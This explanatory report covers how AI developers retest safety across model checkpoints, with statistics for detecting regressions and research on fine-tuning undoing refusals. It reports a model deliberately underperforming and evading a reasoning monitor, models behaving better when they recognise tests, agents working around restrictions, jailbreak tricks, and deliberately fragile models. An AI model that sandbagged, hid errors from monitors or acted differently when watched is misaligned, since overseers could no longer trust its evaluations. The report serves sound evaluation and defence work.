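A model that no longer refuses may still make mistakes on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do poorly on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These results don't mean that Astra held back in the real tests.

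A helpful-only result can stand for later checkpoints only if the later training changed refusals, tone or format rather than skills, the product offers no stronger tools or longer reasoning than the testers used, and the result is well clear of the threshold. Some support comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 models to be helpful-only and found that refusals fell greatly while accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. If removing refusals leaves knowledge in place, adding them probably does too. But multiple-choice questions test recall, and performance on a long hacking task could change differently. After reinforcement learning on code, mathematics or agent tasks, the developer should build a new helpful-only version, or at least run a bridging test.

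### Reporting results before and after mitigations

Bowen and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should publish both kinds of result. Tests before mitigations estimate what someone could do with the model after getting past its protections, whether through a jailbreak, by fine-tuning the refusals away or by stealing the weights. Tests after mitigations show how well the protections work. The right response depends on the combination:

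| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but fix refusals before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | Restricted access may be safe; protect the weights and limit fine-tuning | Don't release in any form without stronger protections |

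Knowing the model's place in the table also helps in choosing which tests to repeat. A model at the top right is safe only because it lacks the capability, so a training stage that teaches it chemistry could immediately make it dangerous. A stage that makes the model more agreeable is more concerning at the bottom left, where the model is safe only because it refuses.

A model's classification depends on where the developer sets the limits. GPT-4o and o1, the two strongest models in the earlier chemistry comparison, count as dangerous if the limit is 60% accuracy but not if it is 80%. Bowen and colleagues call their limits arbitrary and used them only as an illustration. They also measured compliance on only 39 dangerous questions.

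A developer that updates its models often has good reason to test both capabilities and refusals, since further training can undermine whichever safety argument it relied on. One argument is that the model can't help build a weapon, and the other is that it reliably refuses to. An objection to testing both is that either argument is enough on its own. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide planning. Refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the protections would be ready for a dangerous one, and capability results show what would happen if the protections failed. The case for testing both is weaker for a small model that is far below every threshold and won't have a successor.

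Critics also argue that capability tests can't establish the worst case, because better prompts or tools may reveal more. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest treating each result as a lower limit on the model's capability and adding a safety margin. The tests are still useful because a high score is a clear warning, even though a low one is less reassuring.

They also concede that their proposal is mainly about misuse. Knowing what a model can do and what it refuses doesn't tell us whether it would deceive its user or overstep its instructions unprompted, so separate agent and deception tests have to cover that.

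The most practical objection is that a helpful-only model is dangerous. A developer that makes one only for testing creates another set of weights to protect, and these would be more useful to a thief than the released version. Bowen and colleagues propose strict security and limited access. That seems sufficient for companies that already guard their weights well. For others, an adjusted score from the ordinary model may be better, at least while even its upper limit is below the threshold. Detailed results could also help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues would accept developers publishing only whether a model crossed a threshold and sending the details to a government institute.

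A survey of practice in early 2025 found that OpenAI reported results from both before and after mitigations for o1, while Anthropic reported only those from before and Google only those from after. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies that summer, lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as having tested helpful-only models. Outside testers usually had access only to the version with safeguards. That has begun to change. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint as well as two configurations with safeguards.

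### Which checkpoints developers have tested

Recent system cards mostly report results for the released model. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, its results for Opus 5 come from the final snapshot with its safeguards. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic usually tests several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. The trend is useful because one low score in a rising series is more likely to come from a faulty test than from a real loss of ability.

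xAI, which makes the Grok models, has changed its practice. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that every evaluation used a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, but outside testers assessed the refusal policy on an early snapshot. That is the wrong way round for a refusal test, which is among the results most likely to change before release.

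OpenAI's practice also varies by test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) appears to credit the company with running the final safety tests of GPT-5 on the version it released. For Astra, SecureBio took its main capability scores from a pre-release checkpoint, and Apollo tested for covert behaviour on a near-final checkpoint. The capability scores probably still apply to the released model, but it is less certain that Apollo's results do, because they concern default behaviour. The comparison figures for older models in Astra's card can come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

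OpenAI judged that tests of a near-final o1 checkpoint still applied after more post-training. In December 2024, thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published data didn't describe the model people could use, and that the capability scores were too low to take seriously even for an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's reasoning is easier to defend for knowledge than for behaviour. Publishing the results of a bridging test on both checkpoints with the card would have helped readers check that reasoning.

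Google's documents are less specific about checkpoints. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) notes that Google may add evaluations to its model cards as a model changes. Both statements support re-testing, but neither identifies the checkpoint that produced a given score.

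### An invented release, worked through

Suppose a company has tested Checkpoint A of its model on biology, cyber, refusals and agent behaviour. It then runs DPO to make the answers warmer and reduce needless refusals, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, to produce Checkpoint B. About 20% of the weights have changed, which answers the first question but doesn't otherwise affect the decisions. All the figures here are made up.

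To test capability, the company also needs a helpful-only version of B. It makes one by putting the helpful-only version of A through the same coding stage, without the preference pairs that teach refusals.

| Test | Result on A | Decision for B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4% unsafe answers, 6% needless refusals | Repeat | DPO was meant to change these |
| Jailbreaks | 95% blocked | Replay, then search for new ones | Reducing needless refusals may have weakened necessary ones |
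| Agent tests | Worked around a restriction in 3% of runs | Repeat with the product's tools | Rewards for finished code may encourage shortcuts |
| Activation classifier | Caught 92% of harmful answers | Check, retune and repeat | Both stages changed the activations |
| Biology questions | 61%, threshold 80% | Repeat on both versions | They take an hour and serve as the bridging test |
| Biology laboratory study | 6-point advantage, threshold 20 | Bridge | Neither stage taught biology, and the result is far from the threshold |
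| Hacking tasks | 41% solved, threshold 45% | Repeat in full on both versions | The coding stage may have taught relevant skills, and the result is close |

For the bridging test, the company decides that a rise of more than 3 percentage points will trigger a new laboratory study. The helpful-only version of A now scores 62%, one point more than before because the grading software has changed, and the helpful-only version of B scores 63%. The rise is below the threshold, so the company keeps the laboratory result and states in its system card that the result came from A.

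But the helpful-only version of B solves 48% of the hacking tasks, which puts the model over the threshold. The company now has to rely on its safeguards to prevent misuse, so it can release the model only if they pass the jailbreak and classifier tests.

The refusal test then shows that needless refusals have fallen to 2%, but unsafe answers have risen to 7%. The company adds a short extra round of DPO to correct this, which produces Checkpoint C. The refusal, jailbreak, agent and classifier results for B no longer describe the model the company will release, so it repeats those tests on C. It also repeats the biology questions on a helpful-only version of C and compares the score with A's, because the laboratory study used A. It doesn't repeat the hacking tasks, because it already treats the model as over the threshold and no higher threshold is within reach.

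The company could have avoided some of this work by testing refusals and agent behaviour first. Those results are the most likely to lead to more training, so it makes sense to get them before spending weeks on anything else.

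## Telling a real change from noise in repeated tests

When a developer repeats a safety test on a new checkpoint, the score nearly always changes a little. Some of the change may come from the training, and the rest is chance, because the model draws its tokens at random and the test contains only a sample of the requests users could make. A developer who treats every small rise in failures as a safety regression will waste weeks of work, but dismissing them all as noise will eventually lead to releasing a worse model.

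### Changing only the checkpoint

As in a bridging test, both checkpoints need the same prompts, tools and grader. The system prompt and sampling settings should match too, and ideally the hardware and software.

Scores can change even when the same test is repeated with the same command. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran one command twice on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 25,000 benchmark questions. In the second run, 1.3% of the scores flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. The cause is rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, where the order of additions slightly affects the result. The flips mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points.

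Refusals are less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how randomly the model picks tokens). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, verdicts still varied for 5% to 12% of the requests, partly because the grader was inconsistent.

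*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. If a model starts its answer with a refusal 60% of the time in normal use, it may refuse every time at temperature zero, and the test will miss the 40% of answers that don't start with a refusal.

It is better to keep the product's settings, sample several answers to each prompt and average their scores. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Each further answer helps less, because extra answers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited set of prompts.

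Testing a prompt only a few times can miss occasional failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples. But a model that fails on a prompt 10% of the time has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of passing all three.

### Pairing the results by prompt

In an invented example, two checkpoints each answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts once. The old one fails on 20 and the new one on 32. If we treat these as two separate samples, with an average failure rate of 2.6%, the usual test statistic is

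$$z = \frac{0.032 - 0.020}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.026 \times 0.974 / 1000}} \approx 1.7$$

The conventional cut-off is 1.96, so the result is inconclusive. But this calculation ignores the fact that both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Sorting the prompts by both results gives more information:

| | New checkpoint passes | New checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old checkpoint passes** | 962 | 18 |
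| **Old checkpoint fails** | 6 | 14 |

Only the 24 prompts with different results tell us which checkpoint is worse. If neither is, each of them is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=18}^{24} \binom{24}{k} \frac{1}{2^{24}} \approx 0.02$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It gives fairly good evidence that the new checkpoint fails more often, but the size of the increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.2 points.

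Readers can't get this answer from the totals alone. If 30 prompts had newly failed and 18 had newly passed, the totals would still be 20 and 32 failures, but $p$ would be about 0.11. If a system card reports only two percentages, outside readers can run only the weaker, unpaired test.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for a decline, which would halve the $p$-value in the example to about 0.01. This choice is reasonable for a regression test if the developer makes it before seeing the results. They studied compressed models rather than alignment training, but the counting works the same way.

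They also recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to flip, which nearly halved the number of questions in one of their benchmarks. This seems risky for safety tests, because a prompt that the old checkpoint always refused would be among the first dropped. A new failure on that prompt could be the most important result in the test.

With several answers per prompt, the developer can calculate each prompt's change in failure rate and then the standard error of those changes. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual normal approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred prompts. They recommend Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical methods.

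These methods also assume that the prompts are independent, but many safety tests contain several rewordings of the same request. If the 18 new failures in the example all came from rewordings of two requests, they would be evidence about only those two requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions of each request and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

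Miller's formula for planning a test shows how many prompts a developer needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ at the 5% level, it is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the differences between the two checkpoints' scores on each prompt. In the example, $V$ is about 0.024 and $\delta$ is 0.012, so the developer needs about 1,300 prompts, and somewhat more with the exact test. If the change were half as large and $V$ stayed the same, it would take four times as many.

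### When a test finds no failures

A model that fails 1% of the time has a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of passing 300 independent prompts, so no failures in 300 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. When there are no failures, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

Two checkpoints can differ in safety even when neither fails any prompt in a test. Suppose training raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. By Kaur's figures, on a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, the old checkpoint would have no failures 95% of the time and the new one would have none 59% of the time. More than half the time, neither checkpoint would fail, although the new one is ten times as likely to fail on each prompt. A developer would need about 3,000 prompts to have a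 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the new checkpoint.

What counts as a trial also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers out of all 1,640, which would be closer to what users experience. In expert red-teaming, a whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt builds on the last.

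### When many tests run at once

If a developer runs 40 test suites at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, about two will give a false alarm. If the suites are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The library applies both across every comparison, so the user can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

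The $p$-value of 0.02 in the worked example would fail Holm's test if it were one of 40. It still shouldn't be ignored, since missing a real safety regression is usually worse than repeating a test. A sensible compromise is to test again on fresh prompts when a $p$-value is below 0.05, and to apply Holm's correction before claiming publicly that a model has changed. A second round at the 5% level would reduce two false alarms to an average of 0.1. It should use more prompts than the first round, or it may also miss a real change.

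In simulations, Kübler and colleagues found that pooling the questions from all benchmarks was the best way to detect a decline that affected every benchmark, but looking at the largest drop on any one benchmark was better when only one was affected. Combining safety suites into one score could therefore hide a decline in a single kind of refusal.

### A different checkpoint or a worse recipe?

A paired test can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that the new training data or method caused the difference. Retraining the same model with only a different random seed can also change the score.

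In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with some runs on answers written by the Llama model itself, this produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

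Fine-tuning made both the Llama and Mistral models comply with more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through one dataset complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the training seed. That is a difference of about 40 prompts, and a developer who trained only once could have reported either figure. Results from repeated tests of a single checkpoint also varied more after fine-tuning than before. A higher temperature raised the average compliance rate of the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral.

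The paired test is enough to decide whether to release a particular checkpoint, because users will get that checkpoint whatever caused its behaviour. But to find out whether a new preference dataset weakens refusals, a developer needs several fine-tuning runs with the old data and several with the new. These runs are affordable for small models, but probably not for a full-sized one.

### How the benchmark and grader can change the conclusion

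Members of the same team later tested whether the choice of measurement could reverse a result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful, and the grader that comes with SORRY-Bench judged whether the model had complied.

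After training on school mathematics, the 8B Llama model was clearly less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of prompts, BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who had used only one of them would have concluded that the training made the model either less harmful or more harmful, depending on which one they used.

The graders also disagreed about the smallest Llama model. As it trained for longer on general instructions, its harmfulness score fell while its compliance score rose overall. Both graders can be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with general, safe information. But a developer has to decide before testing whether compliance or harmfulness counts as a failure.

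Sometimes the grader is wrong. Training on multiple-choice science questions led Qwen models to answer safety prompts with a single letter, and the grader, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The measured harmfulness of the 4B Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, probably largely because of this error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity (how unexpected the text is to another language model), which can reveal incoherent answers.

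Even if the same grader scores both checkpoints, the measured failure rate can change when safety hasn't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's answers become less accurate on another's. Suppose two checkpoints both fail on 2% of prompts, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of the old checkpoint's safe answers and 2.2% of the new one's, because the new one has a warmer tone. The measured failure rate then rises from 3.0% to 4.2%.

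Graders can also fail to apply a new safety policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that their verdicts were unlikely to change when the definition of safety in their instructions conflicted with their existing one. If a developer has just trained a model to answer more harmless biology questions, such a grader may count the improvement as a regression.

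Pairing makes these mistakes easier to catch. In the worked example, the two checkpoints got different results on 24 prompts, and a person could read both answers to all of them in an afternoon. They should also read a sample of the other answers, since a grader can miss the same failure in both checkpoints.

### Training on material close to the test

A safety score can improve without the model becoming safer, even when the statistics are sound. If the new training data contains the test prompts or close variants, the model can learn to refuse familiar wording without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur notes that attackers have got past refusals by putting requests in the past tense, translating them, encoding them or presenting them as role-play.

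Searching the training data for the test prompts finds copies but can miss paraphrases. A better check is to run both checkpoints on the usual test and on held-out prompts, which the developer has kept away from training. The figures here are invented:

| Prompts | Old checkpoint fails | New checkpoint fails | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| Held-out prompts | 9% | 7% | 2 points |

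The old checkpoint scores about the same on both sets, so the held-out prompts aren't much harder. If the two improvements differ by more than chance would explain, about four of the six points probably come from familiarity with the test.

Held-out prompts become less useful as they are reused, even if nobody trains on them. If ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 3% and their errors are independent, the lowest failure rate measured among them on 1,000 prompts will average about 2.2%. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its safety, so the final figure should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

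Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out prompts under controlled access. The argument for these prompts is strong, but Kaur doesn't measure how often they would expose contamination, and their success rate on safety tests is uncertain. They also can't reveal a weakness that their writers didn't think of.

### When the model recognises the test

Held-out prompts don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. This problem made Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret. Adding more prompts doesn't help much either. Kaur points out that a model that has inferred it is being tested may follow a single policy throughout, so 10,000 clean answers could reflect one decision to behave well. Dividing three by the number of trials then no longer gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate, because the trials aren't independent.

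Leaving out the runs in which the model mentions a test, as OpenAI did with Astra, can't catch unwritten awareness, so more realistic scenarios try to prevent recognition in the first place. Ordinary benchmarks are easy to tell from normal use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the messages. (The messages came from everyday use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.)

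Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, removes much of this difference. This method works better for chat than for agent tasks, where the developer usually has to simulate the tools and accounts, and the model may detect the simulation.

A developer can check whether a realistic scenario works by trying it on a model known to misbehave, which Kaur calls a positive control. If the scenario exposes that model in 90% of campaigns and wrongly flags an acceptable one in 10%, a clean campaign reduces the odds that a new model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it flags the acceptable model in 85% of campaigns, the factor is only 1.5. But a release candidate may be better at recognising tests than the control model, in which case the scenario is less reliable for the candidate than it was for the control.

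Deployment data avoids artificial scenarios and provides far larger samples. To detect a rise in failures from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 235,000 conversations with each version. That many is impractical for most tests but easy to collect from a popular product. The developer can't pair the results by prompt, but can assign users to the two versions at random so that the groups are comparable.

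The drawback is that users encounter any failures first, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Rare failures are also hard to count automatically. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would raise about 235 false flags in 235,000 conversations, compared with 24 real failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. People would have to read the flagged conversations before the developer could trust the comparison, and privacy rules may limit how many they can read.

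## Why a passed test does not cover the next update

A developer can repeat safety tests on a new checkpoint only once it exists. It would be useful to know earlier how today's checkpoint will behave after its next round of training, especially if the weights are public and someone else will do that training. A safety score is a poor guide because two models with the same score can respond very differently to the same update.

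### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Both models became more harmful, though less so than after training on harmful examples. The researchers followed Meta's official recipe for fine-tuning Llama, so a well-meaning customer could easily have got the same result.

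They suggested two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training only on helpful answers may upset the balance between helping and refusing.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether new material is to blame. In some of the harmless fine-tuning runs described earlier, they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that the Llama model had written itself. Training on those weakened its refusals much less than training on the original answers, and with one dataset the model was slightly safer after the first pass than before it. The unfamiliar text therefore seems to matter more than the process of fine-tuning, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy data preserves a model's other skills. (The paper calls both of its open models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If the researchers used those, the models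 had little safety training to lose.)

Results for newer models vary more, and in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues they depended on the benchmark. The open models in both projects have at most 8 billion weights, so we can't infer from these results how much a large commercial model from 2026 would lose.

Companies that sell fine-tuning can add their own checks. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, the new models complied with fewer harmful requests on average than the original, but one sometimes produced threats and sexual insults that the researchers hadn't seen from the original. The service's log shows that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating one new model against its usage policies before enabling it. The log doesn't include the tests or the pass mark, and OpenAI may have added other safeguards, so the experiment can't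 isolate what the training did to the weights. Customers still need to test the model in their own product, because the provider only checks it against the provider's rules.

Further training can also remove safeguards deliberately, so a developer that releases weights can't assume that its refusals will survive.

### A theory of how alignment changes

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to explain why alignment is so easy to reverse. Their alignment score is the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt $x$ from some chosen set:

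$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y \text{ acceptable}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

In practice a judge model labels each answer as acceptable or not, so an ordinary safety test estimates $S$. If the judge labels 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable, the estimate is 0.93.

They then work out how one small step of SFT changes $S$. The full formula covers every position in an answer, but the simplest case has one-token answers and assumes that raising one token's score leaves the other scores alone:

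$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i p_i(a_i - b_i)}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the training data, $a_i$ is its probability when the model answers acceptably, and $b_i$ is its probability when the model doesn't. The driving force is positive if the training data resembles the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones. The rebound force doesn't depend on the training data, and it usually lowers the score in a model that mostly answers acceptably.

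The rebound happens because each SFT step raises the scores of the tokens in the data and lowers every token's score in proportion to its current probability. If a model always refuses with the same word, that word has nearly all the probability, so SFT lowers its score sharply. Each score would fall much less if the same probability were spread over ten different refusals.

Suppose $S = 0.9$ and the unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. For a model with a single refusal, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. For a model with ten equally likely refusals, it is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. If the new training data contains none of these tokens, the driving force is zero, and the score of the model with a single refusal falls about 11 times as fast as that of the model with ten.

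Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both more reversible. The factor $S(1-S)$ complicates this, because it shrinks towards zero at both extremes. If acceptable and unacceptable answers are equally concentrated, the pull back is strongest at a score $S$ of about 0.79, and at 0.99 it is only a tenth as strong. In this simplified case, a very safe model would decline slowly at first and then faster, so a short round of training could look harmless even though a longer one would be harmful.

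For longer answers, the theory adds a matrix that describes how much learning from one text changes the model's predictions on another. The theory assumes that this matrix stays fairly stable during training. It gives more weight to early tokens, which fits the evidence that alignment often affects the start of a response.

### What the theory predicts

The theory makes three predictions. Training should be easy to reverse in either direction, a narrower set of answers should make the reversal faster, and a model should relearn behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after its score has returned to the starting point. Huang and colleagues tested these with up to three stages of SFT:

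1. They trained a model towards some behaviour, such as safe answers.
2. They trained it on the opposite behaviour, or on unrelated instructions, and watched the score fall back.
3. They trained it on the data from the first stage again.

The experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, each first briefly trained on general instructions. The safety tests excluded Qwen because its base version already showed signs of safety training. Other tests covered emergent misalignment and positive or negative film reviews.

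The second stage quickly returned the models to their starting scores no matter how long the first stage ran, so extra training on the same safe answers did little to make safety last. Misaligned models also recovered after a few steps on good data.

To test the effect of narrowness, the researchers made four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. One used a single fixed refusal, another picked from ten refusals, a third used a stronger model's safe answers, and the last rewrote those in ten styles. Models trained on more varied answers reached higher safety scores and lost them more slowly, even when the next training stage used only harmless general instructions. A developer could apply this result by varying the refusals in its training data. The four sets also differ in length and content, so variety may not be the only cause.

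The third prediction matters most for testing. For each model, the researchers picked a second-stage checkpoint whose safety score was within half a percentage point of its starting value, or had only just passed it. They then repeated the first stage's training. Models that had spent longer in that stage the first time learned faster, even though their safety scores had showed no remaining effect from it.

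The output probabilities explain how this could happen. In one series of runs with Gemma, the typical probability of a token in the original safe answers was 25% before any safety training. At the matched checkpoints, it was 32% after a first stage of 128 steps and 35% after one of 1,024, although they all had the same safety score within the tolerance. The model had retained the safe answers to some extent, but did not give them more often.

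Training on good data repaired a misaligned model, but the misalignment returned quickly when the model was trained on the bad data again. A tester who approves a repaired checkpoint should therefore record what went wrong and which data caused it, because the checkpoint may become misaligned again more easily than one that never had the problem.

Huang and colleagues call their results "consistency evidence" because they couldn't measure the two forces directly in a language model. Their misalignment tests used only 44 prompts. The experiments cover SFT on limited data, not DPO or RLHF, so they are better evidence about what later fine-tuning does to a model than about alignment training as a whole.

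### Aligned now and aligned after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, ask whether any amount of ordinary testing could guarantee good behaviour after an update. They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give. One pair might be a request for a bomb recipe and a working recipe. A model $f_\theta$ is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair:

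$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O}$$

Post-update alignment is stricter. The model must also avoid every forbidden pair after one gradient step on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$, whatever the step size $\alpha$:

$$f_{\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta;\mathcal{V})}(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O} \text{ and every } \alpha \ge 0$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the static definition, so a model with post-update alignment is always statically aligned. The theorem is that a statically aligned model can lack post-update alignment, and that no test based only on inputs and outputs can be used to determine which models have it, even with unlimited questions.

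The two-weight model $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ shows why a passed test does not cover the next update. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have a product of 1, so they give the same output for every input.

Now train each of them for one step on a single example, with input 1 and target 1.1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. Both models output 1, so both have an error of −0.1. The gradient on each weight is the error times the other weight:

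| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Change in $w_1$ | $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.01$ | $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ |
| Change in $w_2$ | $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.01$ | $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.1$ |
| Weights after | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output after | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The balanced model moves slightly towards the target, while the lopsided one overshoots it and ends up nine times as far away as it started. If 2.00 were a forbidden output, both models would have passed every test before the update, but only one would pass afterwards.

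A smaller step size of 0.001 would have been safe for the lopsided model, raising its output only to about 1.01. But a model with weights (100, 0.01) also outputs 1 before the update, and at that step size its output again jumps to about 2.

The theorem itself requires at least two inputs and two hidden units, so the two-weight model illustrates it without being a case of it. With only one hidden unit, the output after this step can't be lower than about 1.02, whatever the weights. With two or more, Bakman and colleagues can choose weights that leave every current output unchanged and produce any output they like, for one chosen input, after the update. They do this by putting an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between two layers:

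$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)$$

The two matrices cancel when the model runs, but they change the gradients, because the gradient on each layer depends on the weights in the other. A second theorem shows that a model with more hidden units can hide more forbidden outputs.

Among other conditions, the proof requires the model to make some error on the update data, because otherwise the gradient would be zero and the weights wouldn't change. It covers only squared error and a step that trains just the last two layers, although the researchers expect it to extend to other losses. More importantly, it shows that fragile models exist, not that they are common. If ordinary training rarely produces fragile models, a passed test can be useful evidence about the next update, but it can't guarantee that the updated model would pass too.

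The theorem applies only to tests of inputs and outputs. Anyone who saw the weights 10 and 0.1 would know the second model was lopsided. Nobody can read the weights of a large language model that easily, but the theorem doesn't rule out tests that inspect them.

### Language models that fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues tested whether language models can be this fragile by building fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They compared these with the ordinary versions before and after a single gradient step on harmless data, either general instructions (Alpaca or Dolly) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

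| Model | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly | After a step on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model scored almost ten points higher for safety than the ordinary one, so a tester would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary model. One training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples then removed nearly all of the fragile model's refusals on this test. On two other sets of harmful requests, the fragile models still gave safe answers about half the time.

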